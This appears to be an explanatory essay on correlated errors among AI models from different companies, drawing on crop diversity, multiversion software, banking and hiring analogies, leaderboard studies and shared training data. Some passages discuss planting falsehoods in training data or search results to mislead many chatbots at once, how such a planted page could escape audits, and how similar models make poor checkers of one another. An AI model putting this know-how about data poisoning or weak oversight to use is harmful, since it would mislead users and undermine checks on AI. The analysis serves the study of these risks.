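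Results across many species are more modest than those from Yunnan. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other hosts, mostly invertebrates. Surveys of wild populations showed no consistent relationship between diversity and parasitism.

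Crops may benefit more from diversity than wild populations do, partly because breeders know which varieties resist which diseases and can choose the mixture accordingly. In the wild, parasites may infect the most common hosts more, which gives rare types an advantage. Heavy parasitism can then produce diversity, which hides any protection that diversity gives. Nobody chose the variety among AI providers for resistance to manipulation, so the figure for crops probably overstates the protection it gives.

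### Separately written programs

In one approach to building safety-critical systems, several teams write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers have long hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

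Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

Voting still helped. An average version failed about 700 times in a million. Based on the published counts, a majority vote of three versions would have failed about 37 times in a million, averaged over every possible trio, which is a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one in a million. Shared failures therefore removed most of the expected benefit, but what remained was still useful. On every input, at least 19 of the 27 versions were right, so a vote of all 27 would never have failed.

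In a later paper, *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson looked for the causes. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. People who work separately can still fail on the same cases because some cases are hard for everyone, like the hard questions in the earlier panel example. AI companies that share training data have another reason to err together that the students didn't have.

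The encouraging part of the result applies less well to deliberate manipulation, because Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random and shared failures were rare among them. Someone who knew the 1,255 inputs that caused shared failures and could choose the system's inputs could have made many of the three-version systems fail at will.

### One dominant operating system

In software security the adversary is human, which makes the comparison with manipulation closer. In September 2003, a month after the Blaster worm had spread through computers running Microsoft Windows, Geer, Bace and colleagues published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the risks of Microsoft's dominance. They argued that when nearly all computers run the same system, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it almost everywhere, and each infected machine can go on to attack others just like it. Dominance also attracts attackers,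 since effort spent on the commonest system reaches the most victims. Geer and colleagues added that Microsoft had made matters worse by tying its products tightly together to keep customers from leaving, which made the software complex and therefore prone to flaws. They wanted governments to weigh this risk in competition policy and in their own purchasing. (A trade association whose members included Microsoft's rivals published the report.)

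Birman and Schneider (2009) replied to this argument in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, where they grouped attacks by what the attacker exploits. Uniformity helps against attacks that exploit badly chosen settings, because experts can work out safe settings once and apply them everywhere. Other attacks abuse trust that a system has granted to a person or another machine, and running a different operating system does little to prevent them. Uniformity is most dangerous when attackers exploit flaws in the program itself. For those attacks, they recommended automated diversity, in which every computer runs the same product but with automatic variations, such as a different arrangement in memory, so that an attack written for one machine fails on most others. They concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

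Geer's point about incentives applies to chatbots with little change, since a manipulator with a limited budget would start with the product that has the most users. Central repair also carries over, because one company can correct an answer for all its users at once. Automated diversity is harder to transfer. Chatbots already choose their words partly at random, so two people may get differently phrased answers, but both answers rest on the same training data and often the same pages. For real protection, a company would have to vary the evidence, perhaps by sending users' questions to different indexes. That still wouldn't protect anyone from the company's owner, who controls all the indexes.

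### When every bank diversifies in the same way

The corn growers and Microsoft's customers became uniform by each relying on a single product. Banks can become uniform by diversifying, as Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) explain in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over many kinds of asset. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, they all own the same portfolio, and losses that ruin one bank will ruin the others too.

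Take two banks and two assets. Each asset has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 60%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its holdings.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

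A bank that holds half of each asset survives a moderate loss in one of them. It fails if either asset suffers a severe loss (a 3.96% chance) or if both suffer moderate ones (0.64%). Each bank is less than half as likely to fail as before, but the two now always fail together, so the chance of both failing is more than four times as high.

Whether society should prefer separate portfolios depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. If it is twice as bad, diversification is better because it reduces the average number of failures. In this example, separate portfolios become preferable only when a double failure is more than five times as bad. Beale and colleagues, who include the ecologist Robert May, generalize this in a model where the cost to society rises faster than the number of failed banks. As joint failures become costlier, the best arrangement moves towards banks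 that hold different mixtures. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), by May and Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, applied this reasoning to the financial crisis, before which banks had diversified individually but grown more alike as a group.

An AI company that trains on as much of the web as it can is like a prudent bank that diversifies its holdings. Its model is less exposed to any one publisher's errors than a model trained on a single newspaper would be. But if every company does the same, a falsehood common enough to sway one model is likely to sway the others. People who ask only one chatbot have good reason to want the one trained on the widest range of sources, so customers push companies towards the same training data, just as self-interest pushes banks towards the same holdings.

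But readers, unlike a failed bank's depositors, can get breadth by combining several narrow sources themselves. If few did so, regulators who wanted AI companies to hold different portfolios would be asking most users to accept less accurate answers every day in return for a smaller risk that everyone is misled at once. The threshold of five comes from the invented numbers above, and nobody has a comparable figure for false beliefs.

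### Shared algorithms in hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, ask whether uniformity can do harm even without a shock such as a blight, worm or crash. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, who errs independently of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

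"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that, under two conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each of two firms does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people if both used human evaluators. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in that ranking. The second is that the firm choosing second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

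A small example satisfies both. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. A human evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and otherwise also puts them in random order. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
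|---|---|---|
| A human | 2.271 | 2.262 |
| The algorithm | 2.295 | 2.265 |

In both columns the algorithm is the better choice, so both firms adopt it and each ends up with 2.265, less than the 2.271 each would have had with two human evaluators. The loss arises with the second hire, because firms that share a ranking have to take its runner-up, while a separate evaluator would judge the remaining candidates afresh.

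The loss here is about 0.3%, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than about 54% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan report that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best achievable total is at most twice what the firms actually get, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

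Little of this mechanism applies to facts, because it depends on scarcity. Two firms can't hire the same person, but two people can believe the same true answer, and both gain from using a shared chatbot if it is more accurate than their separate sources. But with facts, as with hiring, independent evaluators collectively know more than one shared evaluator. In the hiring model, that knowledge gets used automatically when the second firm chooses, while with chatbots it gets used only if somebody asks more than one.

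Hedden and Raghavan warn against condemning shared algorithms based on a quick comparison with farming. Their main reply is to the fear that a single hiring algorithm would shut some people out of work altogether. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. Even if both firms use the same algorithm, a candidate the first firm passes over may be the best one left for the second.

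That reply also depends on scarcity, and they acknowledge that it weakens when there is none. Their example is film awards, where every jury can give its prize to the same actor. False claims are similar, because every chatbot can repeat the same one at once. The farming comparison is therefore stronger for information than for hiring, at least when providers share the weakness that a manipulator is exploiting.

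Hedden and Raghavan find arguments on both sides about whether using many algorithms discourages manipulation. When every firm uses the same algorithm, a trick that raises a candidate's score raises it everywhere. When firms use different algorithms, a trick that works on one leaves the candidate's other scores unchanged, while real improvement raises them all. But a candidate might still prefer to pick one firm and learn to fool its algorithm. Similarly, fooling the most popular chatbot could be enough for a manipulator who needs to mislead only some of the public.

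The objection Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling concerns discovery, and it doesn't depend on scarcity. Suppose a thousand people choose one after another between two remedies, each taking the one with the better record so far. If the better remedy has an unlucky start, people abandon it, and nobody collects the results that would restore its reputation. If the people are instead divided into groups that can't see one another's records, each group has its own chance of sticking with the better remedy. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the divided population is more likely to produce records that, when combined, identify the better remedy.

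They add that a little experimentation, or a few people who ignore the recommendation, can be enough to prevent the problem in a uniform system. Their model includes only unlucky starts that happen by chance. A manipulator could cause one on purpose by planting early reports that the better remedy had failed. Separate groups would then help only if the reports didn't reach all of them.

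## How alike are the errors of different companies' models?

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of AI models answered the same exam questions. Researchers can therefore take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies do this far more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

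### Choosing the same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses data from two leaderboards. Helm, run by Stanford University, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The other, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 harder questions. For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions that both got wrong. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, and leaving those questions out keeps this agreement from being mistaken for shared error.

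Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average pair still matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

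Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. A Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both got about 22% of Helm's questions wrong, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. A customer who checked one model's answers against the other's would almost never have seen them differ. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

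The study also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with human ones. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings themselves, because an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

### More accurate models are more alike

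Kim and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predict which pairs of models make the same errors. On Helm, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, the prediction rises by about 13 points, even if they come from different companies. The company matters more on Hugging Face, where sharing a developer adds about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

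Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a more refined measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

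Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions. They would both be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would pick the same wrong option. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they agree on 79% of questions, their agreement exceeds the expected level by 13.7 points out of a possible 34.7, so CAPA is 0.39. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can score 1.

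An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong, so it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA treats them as disagreement, which is what matters for detection. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so it counts two models as nearly alike if one favours option A by 51% to 49% and the other favours B by the same margin.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to combine the best models from several companies, although the study compared stronger and weaker models on one leaderboard and did not track the industry over time.

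Models that make the same mistakes are also poor checkers of each other, because each will approve any error it would have made itself. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others, the markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

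### Faulty answer keys

Accurate models could also appear more alike because the exams' answer keys contain mistakes. For example, an exam might have 1,000 four-option questions and 20 errors in its answer key. All the models answer those 20 questions correctly but are marked wrong. Two weak models are also both wrong on 200 other questions, and two strong models on 20. If the models choose at random among the three wrong options, each pair will match on about a third of these other questions. The weak pair will then seem to match on 39% of its shared errors and the strong pair on 67%, although neither pair has any real tendency to choose the same wrong answer.

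*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of those questions, either the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

But such cases were rare. On 160 questions, all 37 models were wrong, and on most of those they did not agree on an answer. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged fairly evenly from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. The typical pair of models had more than 4,500 shared errors, and every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. A few hundred bad questions could not account for that, though they could distort comparisons among the most accurate models, which make few other errors.

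### Nine judges worth two votes

In the main task of Kohli's study of AI judges, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The nine judges came from seven model families and included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

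The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members kept their individual error rates, for each label and level of difficulty, but voted independently. That panel was right about 94% of the time. Three other tasks gave similar results, with a smaller shortfall where the judges were more accurate:

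| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was still useful to someone who didn't know which judge to trust. On the main task, picking a judge at random would give 67.5% accuracy on average, and taking the majority vote added 4.5 percentage points. The best judge did at least about as well as the panel on every task, but identifying it requires a set of questions with known answers.

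For detection, the individual verdicts are more informative than the averages. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 pairs and wrong on 51. Had they been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, and those verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 29, someone who consulted all nine would have had no warning of the mistake. (On the remaining 22 pairs that every judge got wrong, they split between the two wrong labels.)

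Disagreement among the judges was a weak sign that the majority was wrong. At least one judge dissented in about 90% of the cases where the majority was wrong, but also in 60% of the cases where it was right. Investigating every split would have meant checking 681 pairs to find about 250 wrong verdicts.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. Two same-family pairs are too few for a firm comparison, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes.

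Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. This is probably too high, because Kohli draws labels at random from the hundred given to each item, which assumes that no two people tend to make the same mistakes because of something they share, such as their education.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Because an average correlation can't show how often every model is wrong at once, Chen counted the cases directly, in a pool of up to 67 models from 21 providers that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few failures the rate is uncertain, and the same is true of Chen's other tests:

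| Questions | Every model wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The two science tests drew on the same set of questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7%. Multiple choice hides the questions that no model can answer, because some models guess correctly. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. People rarely give a chatbot a list of possible answers, so the free-response figure is more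 relevant.

The mathematics figure may be too high. A program graded the answers by exact match, and an earlier version was off by 26 percentage points on one model's accuracy before Chen corrected it. The best model in the pool scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for a leading model on problems like these. Some of the 17 failures could therefore come from correct answers that the program marked wrong, or from errors in the answer key. If five did, the all-wrong rate would fall below 4%.

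Even where all the models really were wrong, they did not necessarily agree. Chen's count would include a problem to which 67 models gave 67 different answers. Someone comparing those answers would see that most of them had to be wrong, although the comparison would not help them find the right one. The all-wrong rate is therefore an upper limit on how often a whole panel makes the same error.

In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found that the average correlation on a mixture of fairly easy tests was 0.528 for models from the same company and 0.459 for models from different companies. On a harder test, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380. By the formula for effective votes, five models from different companies would count as 1.8 votes on the easier tests, compared with 1.6 for five from the same company. On the harder test, they would count as 2.0 votes, compared with 1.9.

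Asking different models, regardless of who makes them, helps more than asking one model repeatedly. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between answers from six models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, five answers from the best model are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, and five from different models are equivalent to 1.9. Combining three answers from different models also scored an average of 2.7 points higher than combining three from the best model. On mathematics problems, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

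That advantage depended on the models being about equally accurate. Chen also tried every trio of the 15 models, without matching them for accuracy. On the harder test, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member of the trio, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

### Answers with no right or wrong

Much of what people ask chatbots has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They used another model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. When asked to describe a range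 of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar responses, which came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would have come from a single model.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object mainly to the comparison used to interpret these scores. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible responses to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore scored responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about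 the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. The count of eight models lies between the extremes, since completely interchangeable models would have produced a count of about 22.

Some of the effect remained, as responses from a single model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as responses expressing different ideas. And when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a set of human responses to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for scale, not as a matched baseline.

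Similarity between chatbots' answers to open-ended questions matters for collective knowledge mainly when it affects what they mention. Two chatbots explaining a dispute could both leave out the same side without stating anything false. Similarity in the metaphors and slogans they write is only weak evidence of how often that happens.

### What would independent models look like?

The disagreement over baselines also affects the exam results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that Kim's and Goel's teams used chance rates that don't account for how hard each question is. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and Kim's.) Differences in difficulty alone can make models seem correlated, as in the earlier example of a panel facing easy and hard questions.

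Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. From these they predicted how often each model should be right, and checked whether the models agreed more than those predictions implied. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than independent models would. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank but did not disappear.

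This does not establish that Helm's models are independent, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's models alone, it found almost no excess agreement because it classified the questions they all missed as hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. If every model in a data set shares a weakness, the method will attribute the resulting errors to the difficulty of the questions.

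Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty can explain any pattern of answers without assuming that the models influence or resemble one another. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to treat as expected. They conclude that the Helm data can't establish whether there is a monoculture. The Hugging Face data do show some monoculture, because the models form two clusters that correspond to their developers rather than to the subjects they are good at.

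Other researchers had found that difficulty mattered less. Goel and colleagues saw only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions. Kohli grouped sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, which explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the models' errors were independent, or 14% with finer groups. But Jo and colleagues used a different measure of difficulty from human disagreement, and a question that is easy for people can be hard for every current model.

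Kohli's panel was correct 72% of the time, and explaining its shared errors by the difficulty of the questions would not make its votes more accurate. The explanation does affect whether a more varied set of companies might help. It won't help with questions that are hard for any possible model, but it might with those that are hard only because today's models learned from similar material. Manipulation makes these two cases even harder to tell apart, because a planted falsehood that led every model to the same wrong answer would look like a hard question under this method.

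*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tests two fears about using AI to make decisions about people. One, discussed earlier in connection with hiring, is that every model will reject the same people. The other is that equally accurate models will treat the same person very differently, making the outcome arbitrary. Across 50 models of widely varying sizes, Gorecki and Hardt found real similarity, but also some diversity when they varied the wording of the prompt.

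Users word their questions in many different ways, so tests with one fixed wording may overstate how alike the answers they receive are. Kohli reworded the main task and found that the panel's worth barely changed, but every judge received the same new wording. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. In open-ended writing, Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for something unexpected reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. That is a reasonable request when the user wants a metaphor, but it would be a poor way to get accurate answers to factual questions.

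### From exam questions to contested claims

Exam questions differ from contested public facts in ways that could make these figures too high or too low. Test designers select difficult questions, and MMLU-Pro consists largely of the harder part of an older exam. Chatbots make fewer mistakes on everyday questions, so these figures don't show that every provider is wrong about 5% of what the public asks. On the other hand, exam answers are usually settled and well documented. A claim about last week's news or an obscure product may have only a few sources, and models that rely on them have less other information to correct an error.

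*SWORD* (2026) tests whether models accept true statements from Wikidata, a public database, and reject altered versions of them. In English, different models tended to get the same statements right. But accurate models would overlap even if their errors were unrelated, so the overlap is weak evidence about whether they make the same mistakes.

Multiple-choice tests resemble manipulation in one respect. Examiners write wrong options to tempt people, much as a manipulator wants to offer every model the same plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and therefore more attractive to accurate models, so their 60% match rate may partly measure how well a tempting falsehood works on many models at once. Unlike an examiner, though, a manipulator must first get the claim into the models' training data or search results.

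A test on ordinary questions can easily miss a shared weakness that only an attack would expose. Suppose five chatbots are each wrong on 10% of ordinary questions, independently of one another, and a manipulator plants a page that fools all five on one question. Adding that question to a test of 1,000 others would raise the average correlation between their errors from 0 to only about 0.01. An auditor would conclude that the five were almost independent, even though one person had misled users of all of them.

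Models whose ordinary errors are very similar can still respond differently to an attack. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors in Kohli's panel, but slanted instructions at Google, or a page planted in one company's search results, could affect one model and not the other.

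## Why do separately built models make the same errors?

Rival AI companies train their models on much of the same web, use the same basic design, reward similar kinds of answers and sometimes train on one another's output. Any of these could lead their models to make the same errors, and some questions are hard for every model anyway. Researchers can't separate these causes by comparing finished products, because most commercial models share all of them. They have to change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which they can usually afford to do only with small models.

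### The same web pages

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl as a foundation for training most language models. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies to anyone who wants them. According to the paper, its collection holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Its most frequent sources include blogs, Wikipedia, eBay and the European Union's official site. It leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media.

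Outsiders can measure Common Crawl's share only in training sets that developers have published. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, which was used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. In two other open sets, DCLM and FineWeb, it supplies 100%. Counting documents exaggerates its role somewhat, because a scientific paper is much longer than most web pages. By weight in training, Common Crawl makes up 76% of Dolma 3, scientific PDFs 14% and computer code 7%, according to *SwaFlow* (2026).

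Developers discard most of the pages in a web crawl, and they often use the same tools to do so. Dolma 3 and DCLM use the same program to extract text from each page. For Dolma 3, simple rules then remove pages that are too short or repetitive, a language detector removes those not in English, and a classifier scores the rest for quality. When Graf and colleagues put pages with ordinary reader comments through these filters, about 7% survived. Two teams that each kept 70 of the same 1,000 pages would have about five in common if they chose at random, but all 70 if they used the same filter.

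Real collections partly overlap, by amounts that vary widely. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares collections that separate teams built, many of them from Common Crawl. Two teams working on Turkish both kept the same 13 million documents, or 9.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Among Arabic collections, C4 and CulturaX also shared 9.2 billion tokens, but ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX shared only 0.4 billion.

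Models trained on the same text can learn the same errors, because a model that has only been pre-trained continues a false passage as readily as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models repeated factual errors from their training data, and adds that post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Obscure errors that nobody thought to correct would presumably remain in every model trained on the same pages.

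This might also explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A weak model gets many things wrong that are correct on the web, and which ones it gets wrong is partly luck. Once a model has learned nearly everything it can from the web, its remaining mistakes come from the web's own errors and gaps, as do those of its competitors. This explanation is plausible but hard to test while the leading companies keep their training data secret.

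Outsiders don't know what share of the training text for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok comes from Common Crawl, which filters the companies apply, or how often they repeat the sources they trust most. The training data very likely overlaps substantially, because even a company that runs its own crawler visits the same public web, but nobody outside the companies can measure the overlap.

Two studies of commercial models have tried to infer the effect of shared training text from the models' answers. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four competing companies about the features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they misjudged the same features in the same direction. The study attributes this to their shared training text. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the models also have similar designs and post-training,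 and the comparison can't rule these out as causes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is expected even between sensible forecasters. If two of them give an event chances of 68% and 72% and it doesn't happen, both are too high by about 70 points. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar design as possible causes, but doesn't test any of them.

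### Text that only some companies have

Some training data do differ between companies. Many websites block crawlers or allow them only under a legal agreement, so a company that pays for a publisher's archive can train on text that its rivals lack. This adds variety only if the publisher doesn't sell to everyone, and Reddit, for example, has licensed its discussions to both Google and OpenAI. Companies can also train on what their own users write. xAI has the posts on X, and any provider that trains on its users' conversations has material no competitor can collect.

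Developers who want to train on different text can evidently find it, especially in languages other than English. *RefinedGAW* (2026) crawled German academic websites and found that 88% of the documents it kept had no match in the existing collections it checked. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large multilingual collection of openly licensed text and reports that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped in a comparison with the 1,000 most common websites in FineWeb.

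However, these comparisons match text or web addresses, not claims, so they can miss two articles that repeat the same myth in different words. A company would also normally add such a collection to its web crawl rather than replace the crawl, since a model trained on less text would probably be worse. Every company has a reason to collect everything it can, which tends to make their training data more alike, much as the banks became more alike when they all diversified into the same assets.

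National rules can create differences too. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which gives companies there a reason to filter training text and adjust answers in ways that American companies don't. On subjects the Chinese government cares about, a Chinese model may be less likely to repeat an American falsehood but more likely to repeat an official Chinese one.

### Similar designs and similar rewards

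Nearly all leading models are transformers. It is hard to say how much this contributes to their shared errors, because there is no comparable group of leading models with a different design. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models with the same base architecture matched on more of their errors, but the architecture labels there are broad, and models that share one may also have the same developer, be the same size or derive from the same earlier model.

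Models that share an ancestor can make the same errors, and it is easy to attribute those errors to a shared design instead. In data from Kim and colleagues, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both missed. One of them can process images and the other can't, but Meta built the first from a text model closely related to the second. They inherited their errors, so two transformers trained from scratch might agree much less often.

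Post-training could also make models more alike. Suppose human raters at several companies can't check an obscure claim and prefer whichever answer sounds confident. Each company would then reward its model for confident guesses, even if no two companies hired the same rater. But post-training also removes common misconceptions, so similar methods might eliminate some shared errors while creating others. The net effect is unclear, and design and post-training have the weakest evidence of all the proposed causes.

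### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and train another model, the student, to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and they can reuse each answer as often as they like. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters described the project in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

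DeepSeek has also openly used distillation to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on outputs from its R1 model, so R1 shaped models that carry two other companies' names.

How much distillation happens without permission is disputed. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

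In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. The three US agencies accepted that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objected to its scale, the use of proxies to get around regional restrictions, and breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

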